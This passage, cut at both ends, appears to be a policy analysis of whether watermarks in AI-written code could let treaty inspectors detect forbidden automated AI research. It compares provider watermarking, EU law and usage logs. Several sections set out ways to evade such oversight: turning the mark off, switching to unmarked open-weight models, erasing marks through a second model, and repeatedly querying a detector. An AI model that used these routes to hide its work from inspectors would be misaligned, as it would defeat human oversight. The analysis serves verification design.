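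| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 500 steps | After 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green lists | 99% | 35% | 22% |
| Distilled distortion-free watermark | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Christ and colleagues' method | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 48% | 29% |

The marks survived compression of the model much better than fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they faded fastest in the kind of text used for training. A laboratory that fine-tunes its models on code, as any developer of coding agents would, might therefore weaken the mark in code without meaning to.

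More recent designs last longer under fine-tuning. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train the model and the detector together and expose the watermark to the kind of change that erases it. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, they still detected 70% of marked texts, against 48% for the best earlier method. After 1,500 steps, they detected 37%, against 23%. *SAME* (2026) reports a watermark that can still be verified after fine-tuning on a range of tasks, though its purpose is to show who owns an open-weight model.

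These methods protect a developer from its users, so making the watermark more durable doesn't solve the inspectors' problem. In the schemes of Bakshi et al. and Xue et al., the developer publishes the marked model and keeps the unmarked one private. Under an agreement, the developer is the suspect, and it has the unmarked model on its own computers. Inspectors could insist on marking every model themselves, but they would also have to ensure that the developer kept no other copy and trained no other model. Inspectors with that much control over training would already know a great deal about the developer's research.

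### Checking that the watermark was on

The alternative is to leave the watermark in the sampling step and check the software. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to disclose how strong their watermark is, whether they turn it off for predictable text, and how much text this affects, none of which would reveal anything about the key. They also call for accredited auditors, because disclosure alone can't show how a company manages its keys. An inspector would need access similar to an auditor's to compare what a laboratory declared with what it ran.

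Attestation is one way to verify that the watermark is on. The chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, and the inspector checks that the record matches an approved version with the watermark enabled. Scher discusses attestation for a related purpose, proving which model a chip is running, and finds it difficult because chips and their software are proprietary. The closest precedent is copy protection on digital films and music, which has worked poorly.

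Another way is to run the model again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for customers who want to know whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The verifier uses the prompt, output, model and random seed to work out which token the software should have picked at each step. Where the output has a different token, the verifier measures how far that token's score, including the random part, fell short of the expected token's score. It caps very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens. Small rounding differences between computers cause a few mismatches, but over 98% of tokens agree. With Llama 3.1 8B, the test reliably detected a wrong seed or a slightly wrong temperature within a few thousand tokens.

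This should work for watermarks too. The sampling rule that Karvonen and colleagues test is mathematically the same as Aaronson's, except that the random numbers come from a seed instead of a key. Take the 200-token commit from earlier, and suppose each of its 40 free tokens was an even choice between two options. A simple count should then find at most about four mismatches if the watermark was on. If it was off, the count should be about 20, because the software would have picked the other token about half the time. An ordinary detector using Aaronson's method would reach only about z = 1.4 on the same commit, because it doesn't have the prompt or the model and can't tell which tokens were free.

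A laboratory can reproduce a model's output exactly if it standardises its equipment. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical outputs across 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of Nvidia chip, on tasks that included writing code. A different type of chip changed the model's raw scores slightly, so a verifier would need matching hardware or some tolerance for mismatches.

However, an inspector who can do this has the prompt, which is much better evidence of who directed the work than a watermark. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) treats a watermark as a substitute for a ledger of everything a model has written, with a short key in place of the full record. An inspector with the ledger could look up the commit no matter how little entropy the code had.

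The laboratory may refuse to hand over prompts because they would also reveal lawful trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle make this disclosure unnecessary. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes a way to prove that an authorised model produced an output under a stated policy, without revealing the prompt or the weights. The policy could be to always apply the watermark.

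Generating a proof is too slow to be practical for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a proof for a 200-token commit would take about six days.

A cheaper attestation that covered only the watermark setting might be a reasonable compromise. If it worked, it would bring q close to 100% for the chips it covered, and the absence of a mark in a long file would again be evidence that those chips had not generated it. It would provide no evidence about other chips. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, too few for any known method to find reliably. Running a finished model also takes relatively few chips. An agent could write code on a small undeclared cluster, and an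 engineer could then copy the code into the inspected repository.

### A laboratory that wants to be checked

A laboratory that is keeping its promises has a reason to leave the watermark on, because it wants the other side to trust it. An agreement might allow some agent work and require the laboratory to declare it. Suppose the laboratory declares 50 long commits as agent-written, and the detector flags 80% of such commits when they are watermarked. If the watermark was on, the inspector should get about 40 flags, and fewer than 30 would be very unlikely. If it was off, the inspector would probably get at most one false flag.

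The laboratory could run this test itself and prove the result to inspectors without giving them the key. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) presents zero-knowledge proofs of a detector's result for three watermarking methods.

The watermark would be good evidence about the declared commits. It wouldn't show that people wrote the rest, since a laboratory could leave the watermark on for its lawful agents and off for the others. The laboratory's honest declarations might even make the unmarked code seem less suspicious than it should.

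The agreement could make switching the watermark off riskier by requiring it on all agent output. Turning it off would then be a violation whatever the agent was working on, so an inspector who found a session log with thousands of tokens of unmarked code wouldn't have to decide whether the work counted as restricted research. Scher similarly argues that if laboratories must register research plans in advance, one that bypasses the register can't easily claim that it misunderstood the rules.

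Such a rule would also give employees something simple to report. An engineer would know if a manager had ordered the watermark switched off for one project, whereas it may be debatable whether a new training method breaks a treaty. Scher considers whistleblowers among the most useful mechanisms against secret projects. He points to a US financial regulator's reward programme as a model, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

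### Careless and unauthorised work

People at a laboratory can break rules without their employer's approval, whereas the objection assumes that the laboratory acts as one and plans ahead. A team under pressure might let its agents run for longer than the agreement allows, or someone might set a time limit wrongly. In either case, the agents would probably use the laboratory's standard software, with the watermark on by default.

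Individual carelessness is also easier to catch than a central decision. Suppose a team usually hides its agents' work but forgets to switch off the watermark in one commit out of 20, independently each time. With 29% detection and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, an inspector has about a 1.5% chance of catching any particular commit and about a 77% chance of catching at least one in 100. If the laboratory's leadership instead made one decision for all 100 commits, with the same 5% chance of leaving the watermark on, the inspector would have at most about a 6% chance of seeing any flag, including false positives.

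Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and rogue researchers with few resources. A watermark seems most useful in established companies, where it could expose a team that broke the rules on the company's own systems. A secret state project would probably keep its code in a repository that inspectors never saw. Rogue researchers might use whatever model they could download, without a watermark.

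### What proposals for verifying agreements rely on

Watermarks in code don't appear to be central to any published proposal for verifying an AI agreement. None of Scher's 28 mechanisms is a code watermark. For organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, he favours automated code review and monitoring of what AI models are asked to do and what they write. Many AI companies already screen their models' inputs and outputs for misuse, so adding AI research to the forbidden uses would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything, and watermarks have the same problem. But where the screening does run, it captures the agent's task as well as its code.

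Other proposals concentrate on chips, data centres and access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, examines how to combine mechanisms to offset each other's weaknesses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves the methods for checking research bans to a new division of the treaty organisation.

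*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) comes closer to the inspector's question. It mentions that countries might agree not to use AI for research that could lead to uncontrolled AI development. But it deals with detecting unauthorised development of AI systems and leaves unauthorised *use* to future work. For that, it suggests a licence built into the hardware that could detect forbidden software, which would check the machine rather than the code it produces.

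The item in Scher's list most similar to a watermark test concerns training data. If an agreement limited how much AI-generated text a laboratory could train on, inspectors could run AI-text detectors on the data. They could use a watermark detector for part of this check, but it would miss any text the laboratory had generated with the watermark off.

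## Whether outside model providers could make it work

A laboratory can switch a watermark off only if it controls how the model runs. If it rents its coding model from another company, the provider's computers pick every token, so the code is already watermarked when it reaches the laboratory. The laboratory's engineers can edit the code afterwards, but they have no access to the sampling step or the key.

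This would bring q, the chance that the watermark was on, close to 100% for everything the rented model writes. A missing mark in a long file would then be useful evidence that a person wrote it. It would still mean little in a short piece, because renting a model doesn't add entropy to the code.

For the arrangement to work, six things have to be true:

1. The provider marks its output by default, wherever the laboratory is.
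2. Customers can't turn the mark off.
3. The mark goes into source code as well as prose.
4. Inspectors can run the detector.
5. The provider doesn't answer to the party under inspection.
6. The laboratory has no unmarked model that would do the job about as well.

Providers could meet the conditions on defaults, switches, code and detectors by changing their products, and EU law has already led them to make some of these changes. The conditions on independence and the lack of a substitute depend on politics and the market for models.

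### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark

Anthropic comes closest to what the scheme needs. It announced its watermark on 14 August 2026 mainly for future models, but now lists 19 models that support it, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide, in Claude Code, in the API that other companies' software uses to call the model, and when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic describes no setting that turns it off.

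Six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably watermark their output if the customer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, top_k and top_p. Customers could therefore use these settings to avoid the mark. Top_k limits each draw to the k likeliest tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In the earlier naming example, a model with top_k set to 1 would write `total` every time. The draw would have zero entropy, so a watermark that works by influencing the draw could not affect the output. A programmer might choose that setting only to get the same answer twice. Anthropic lists no such problem for the other 13 models, so an agreement could exclude the six.

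Anthropic may not keep marking output worldwide. It does so now because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region, and it is still evaluating other approaches. A laboratory in California gets marked code as a side effect of a European law. An agreement that relied on worldwide marking would have to require it.

OpenAI leaves more to the customer. Rijo reports that eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex were to get the mark on every plan, but that OpenAI chose not to make it a global default at launch. A month later, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's column, still described the EU launch as under way. For API customers everywhere, marking is off by default and can be turned on for certain models. The Californian laboratory could therefore run its agents through the API and get unmarked code without changing any settings, so the switch-off argument applies to a rented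 model too. However, OpenAI would presumably know which customers had turned the mark on and could tell an inspector.

It isn't clear that OpenAI marks source code. Bonk's (2026) headline, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, mentions code, but OpenAI presents the measure as its approach to *text* provenance, and according to Rijo, OpenAI's documents don't define which Codex output is eligible. Codex also writes prose, such as explanations of its changes, so a promise to mark its text could cover the explanations but not the code. Until OpenAI clarifies this, an inspector shouldn't conclude anything from the lack of a watermark in code from Codex.

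Google's customers have had trouble finding out whether it watermarks text. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) announced the company's decision on 24 July. The maker of a small European game then asked on Google's developer forum whether Google watermarked text from its API (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*). The first person to reply, apparently a Google employee, said that it did not and had no plans to. That person later corrected the answer, saying that text from the API did carry the watermark, as did text from Google AI Studio and from Antigravity, Google's coding tool.

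A further reply confirmed that customers don't need to request the mark, but Google doesn't publish when each model started to carry it. Another customer asked whether the mark also goes into structured output such as JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. This was the question closest to code, and it went unanswered. The customers couldn't check for themselves because Google has no public tool for detecting its watermark in text.

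| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | yes, worldwide | only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU | yes, according to forum replies |
| Customer can turn it off | no setting described, but sampling settings can weaken it on six older models | yes, in the API | no setting described |
| Marks source code | yes, more sparsely than prose | unclear | unclear |
| Who can use the text detector | eligible organisations and some business customers | approved researchers and expert organisations | no public access |

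### What EU law requires for code

All three companies are responding to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. 樊 explains that it requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and Daniel Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, counts OpenAI's command-line version of Codex among them. The maximum penalty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, so a large provider has a strong reason to comply.

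The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the duty into specific commitments that providers can sign. According to PPC Land, these include watermarking free-form text passages longer than 200 tokens. At ten tokens a line, that is about 20 lines of code, so a provider could leave most bug fixes unmarked and still keep its commitment. The commitment may cover even less code if "free-form" excludes programs, which have to follow a grammar and fit the code around them.

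The commitments also include a rule against removing marks, but it covers only "existing metadata markings" that a system can recognise through open standards, according to the text quoted by the news-industry standards body IPTC. For example, a signatory's model that edits a labelled photograph should keep the label. A statistical watermark in code is not metadata, and no open standard lets one company's model recognise another's secret pattern. A laboratory could therefore have one provider's model write a module and another's rewrite it, and neither provider would have broken the rule, even if the rewrite erased the watermark completely.

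The biggest gap in the duty to mark is source code itself. According to Vaughan, the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 exempt it because they treat it as a technical output, not as content that could mislead people. They also exempt comments and docstrings (the short descriptions programmers put at the top of functions), which have the most room for a watermark.

Vaughan's post is a developer's reading from 1 August, and the final wording of the guidelines is more authoritative. If he is right, the law supports the scheme only incidentally. Anthropic marks code because it marks everything its supported models write, and on his reading it could stop marking code without breaking Article 50(2). OpenAI may never have marked code. States that wanted to rely on marked code would have to require it themselves.

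The exemption doesn't cover everything an agent leaves in a repository. Vaughan warns that the duty still applies to a README, the file that introduces a project. The same reasoning would seem to apply to design notes and experiment reports, which agents write at length. These are prose, which has far more entropy than code. OpenAI's figures suggested a detection rate of about 50% for unedited 400-token passages, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If an agent left ten such notes, each with an independent 50% chance of detection, the detector would flag at least one 99.9% of the time.

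An inspector might therefore learn more from the documents that accompany the code than from the code itself. A watermarked note is weak evidence that a model wrote the program, since many engineers write their own code and have a model document it. But a watermarked report that describes last night's experiments and proposes the next ones is much more relevant to a ban on automated research than a watermarked sorting routine is.

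### Whose detector, and whose code

An inspector needs the provider's help to use these marks, because each company has its own key and often its own method. 樊 notes that one company's detector recognises only its own models' output, and that there is no timetable for a common standard. Testing every commit against three providers' keys would also roughly triple the false positives.

Nobody has a settled right to use the detectors for arms control. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to organisations that qualify under the code of practice, such as regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers. A treaty inspectorate might count as a regulator, but the list is meant for a European consumer law. OpenAI decides on each application separately. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. That would be enough for an inspector looking for leads, but not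 for one combining results from many short commits, who would need a score for each.

Anthropic also gives access to some businesses that have to check marks in their own Claude output. That is reasonable for a company with duties under the AI Act, but it would be a serious mistake for a laboratory under inspection, which could keep rewriting its agents' code until the detector no longer found the mark. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that this is why the detector should not be open to everyone. He would limit who can use it and how often, even if OpenAI widens access later. An agreement would need to bar inspected laboratories from the detector while letting inspectors run it thousands of times.

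Confidentiality is a harder problem. To test a file with a provider's detector, the inspector has to send the provider the file, which may contain an AI laboratory's training code. The provider is probably another AI laboratory, and no company would accept an inspection that gave its most valuable software to a competitor. A sealed detector of the kind discussed earlier, installed at the inspection site, would avoid this. The provider would have to supply its key in sealed form, replace the device whenever it changed keys, and keep the old keys, because a repository holds commits from many years.

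### Finding an independent provider

The same problem arises every time the laboratory uses the model, because a coding agent reads the files around its task, and a rented agent therefore routinely sends much of the repository to the provider. A laboratory might accept this from a supplier in its own country under a strict contract. A Chinese laboratory is very unlikely to accept it from an American company, or an American laboratory from a Chinese one.

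But a provider in the laboratory's own country is not independent of the party, because for the purposes of an agreement the party is the state together with the laboratories under its jurisdiction. A government that wanted to hide a research programme could order a domestic provider to turn off the mark for one customer or to use a second key that inspectors don't have. From outside, this would look the same as a laboratory switching off its own watermark. More people in more organisations would have to know about it, so a leak would be more likely, but inspectors would still have to take the party's word for q.

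Even without a government order, a provider has commercial reasons to be lenient with a large customer. OpenAI shelved its first watermark mainly because it feared losing customers to unmarked models. A laboratory that spends heavily on coding agents could negotiate an exemption from marking, unless the agreement forbids such exemptions and someone audits the provider.

The two countries would also start from different places. China already requires AI-generated content to carry labels. According to 樊, providers must add a hidden label to the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. An inspector could learn more from this label than from a statistical watermark, because the content number might lead to a particular request. However, because the label is in the metadata, it would not carry over if an engineer pasted the code into another file.

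Researchers at Chinese universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, are working on statistical watermarks for Chinese text, and some have reached simulated tests on domestic models. Li expects textGrain's method to work in other languages, though settings tuned on English would need adjusting. Chinese providers face no technical barrier to watermarking code. But a rule that only required each side to follow its existing laws would leave some watermarks in American code and hardly any in Chinese code.

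A neutral provider could avoid some of these problems. The parties might license a model, run it in a third country on hardware that both have examined, and let laboratories on both sides rent it for work that the agreement permits. Each side would still expose its code to a service it didn't fully control, and the shared model would have to be good enough that engineers wanted to use it. The parties would also have to set up an institution and a data centre, and the watermark would still be faint in code.

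### Laboratories that have no need to rent

The laboratories most important to an agreement on AI research have the least reason to buy a coding model from an outside provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are providers themselves, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's production code. They may also use their best models internally for some time before releasing them.

The public commitments don't clearly cover a developer's internal use of its own model. Anthropic's cover models launched in the EU and apply wherever Claude is "offered", while Article 50(2), as Vaughan describes it, applies to systems placed on the market. A model that only its developer's staff can use is neither offered nor placed on the market. Anthropic may well leave the watermark on internally, since it applies the mark to the model rather than to each product. But its published commitments don't oblige it to, and an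 inspector couldn't tell from the public service whether it does.

An agreement could require leading laboratories to stop using their own models for coding and rent one another's instead. Apart from the confidentiality problem, this would be an odd requirement, because a developer has to run its own model to test it, and testing a coding model means having it write code. An inspector would then have to distinguish test code from code meant for use, which is no easier than the original question.

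Laboratories without a leading model of their own can use open-weight ones. Several are capable enough for this work. For example, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next both wrote GPU kernels in the experiments that measured the entropy of CUDA code. Google's SynthID-Text is open source, but its developer documentation describes the watermark as a step that people add to their own model's output process, with keys they manage. Someone who wants unmarked code can leave the step out. Developers of open-weight models can put a mark in the weights instead, but further training tends to gradually remove it.

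A laboratory can also rent a marked model for permitted work and run an open-weight model on its own machines for forbidden work, which would make the scheme look more effective than it is. Suppose its agents write 900 permitted commits with the marked model and 100 forbidden ones with the open-weight model. With a detection rate of 29%, the inspector would flag about 261 of the permitted commits and probably none of the forbidden ones, or 26% of all 1,000. An inspector who took 26% as the chance of catching a violation would greatly overestimate it, because the chance of flagging a forbidden commit is only the false-positive rate of 0.01%.

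If the best unmarked model is far behind the best marked one, a laboratory that uses it to avoid the watermark will do slower research and make more mistakes. Some laboratories may decide that avoiding the watermark isn't worth this, but if the gap is small, they lose almost nothing by doing so. The agreement might itself narrow the gap by slowing the leading developers while open-weight models catch up.

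### Who would still be covered

The scheme would still cover groups that rent models because they can't easily run their own. A start-up or a university team may lack the staff to run a large model well, and a commercial coding agent is ready to use the same day. Contractors who write code for bigger laboratories are often in the same position. The scheme would also cover Scher's category of rogue researchers, although a careful one would download an open-weight model.

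Li expects textGrain to work mainly against people who pass on a model's output unchanged, and to do little against carefully rewritten text. In a laboratory, it might catch an engineer who is behind on a deadline and uses a personal Claude subscription to get around the company's limits on agents. The engineer isn't trying to deceive an inspector, so they might commit a long module to the repository much as Claude wrote it.

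An agreement that caps how long agents may work unattended would have to apply to thousands of ordinary teams, most of which would never build a secret cluster to avoid it. A watermark that is on by default could be a useful and easy way to spot-check those teams. It would not reassure a government that fears a deliberate programme in a rival's best laboratory.

### Usage records as an alternative

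If the laboratory rents its model, the provider may have much better evidence than the watermark, which can't show whether a person directed the work or an agent worked alone. The provider's servers handle every prompt and answer, along with the account and time. If the inspector asks about the commit to the training routine, the provider could search the laboratory's account for the week before and find the session that produced the code. A person was directing the work if the session shows an engineer asking for changes one at a time, but an agent was probably working alone if it shows 400 requests in a row between midnight and six in the morning with no message from a person.

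Records also work for code with no entropy. The five-token change that stops `mean_price` from failing on an empty list is far too short to watermark, but it would still appear in the log.

Editing also hides the connection more slowly. A provider can store fingerprints of its output, short numbers computed from each run of, say, 20 tokens, and compare them with fingerprints of the inspected code. A run still matches if none of its 20 tokens has changed. A passage of 400 tokens contains 381 overlapping runs. If an engineer changes 10% of the tokens at random, each run remains unchanged with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so about 46 still match. If the engineer changes 25%, about one run still matches in that passage, and about nine in a module of 3,000 tokens.

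Renaming a common variable would break many more runs. Software that looks for copied programming homework deals with this by replacing every name with the same placeholder before comparing programs.

A match by itself can mislead. At the 0.08 bits per token measured for CUDA kernels, a run of 20 tokens has about 1.6 bits of entropy, so an engineer given the same task might well type the same code. The match becomes convincing if the account and time also fit, for example if the provider's model generated the code for a laboratory's account on Tuesday and an engineer there committed it on Wednesday.

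The watermark adds little if the provider keeps full records and the inspector can see them, but providers don't have to keep such records. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the second draft of the code of practice, describes signed metadata as mandatory but fingerprinting and logging as optional. Customers with trade secrets also have good reason to ask a provider to delete their prompts quickly. A repository keeps its old versions for years, so a watermark in a commit can be useful after the record of the session that produced it is gone, if the provider still has the key.

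A watermark is most useful once code has left the account that produced it. An engineer who uses a personal subscription leaves no record in the laboratory's account, and neither does a contractor who writes a module with Claude Code and delivers it by email. In principle the provider could search every customer's records for the module, but it would have to go through the private work of millions of people on behalf of a foreign inspector. Testing the module for a watermark uses only the laboratory's data.

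The mark doesn't identify the account, but an inspector can still learn something by comparing it with the records of the accounts that the laboratory has declared:

| | Matching record in a declared account | No matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | The provider's model wrote at least part of the code, and the record shows who asked for it. | The code may come from an undeclared account, a contractor or a public project. |
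| No watermark found | The code was probably too short or too predictable, or someone edited it. | A person wrote it, or a model that this provider doesn't run, or the record no longer exists. |

The top right cell is the reason to have the watermark, because there it can reveal that the declared accounts are incomplete. Suppose the detector flags 40 long commits, and the provider finds records for 31 of them in the laboratory's account. The inspector can ask where the other nine came from. If eight turn out to be copies of open-source files, that leaves one commit to ask about in an interview, and it has an engineer's name on it.
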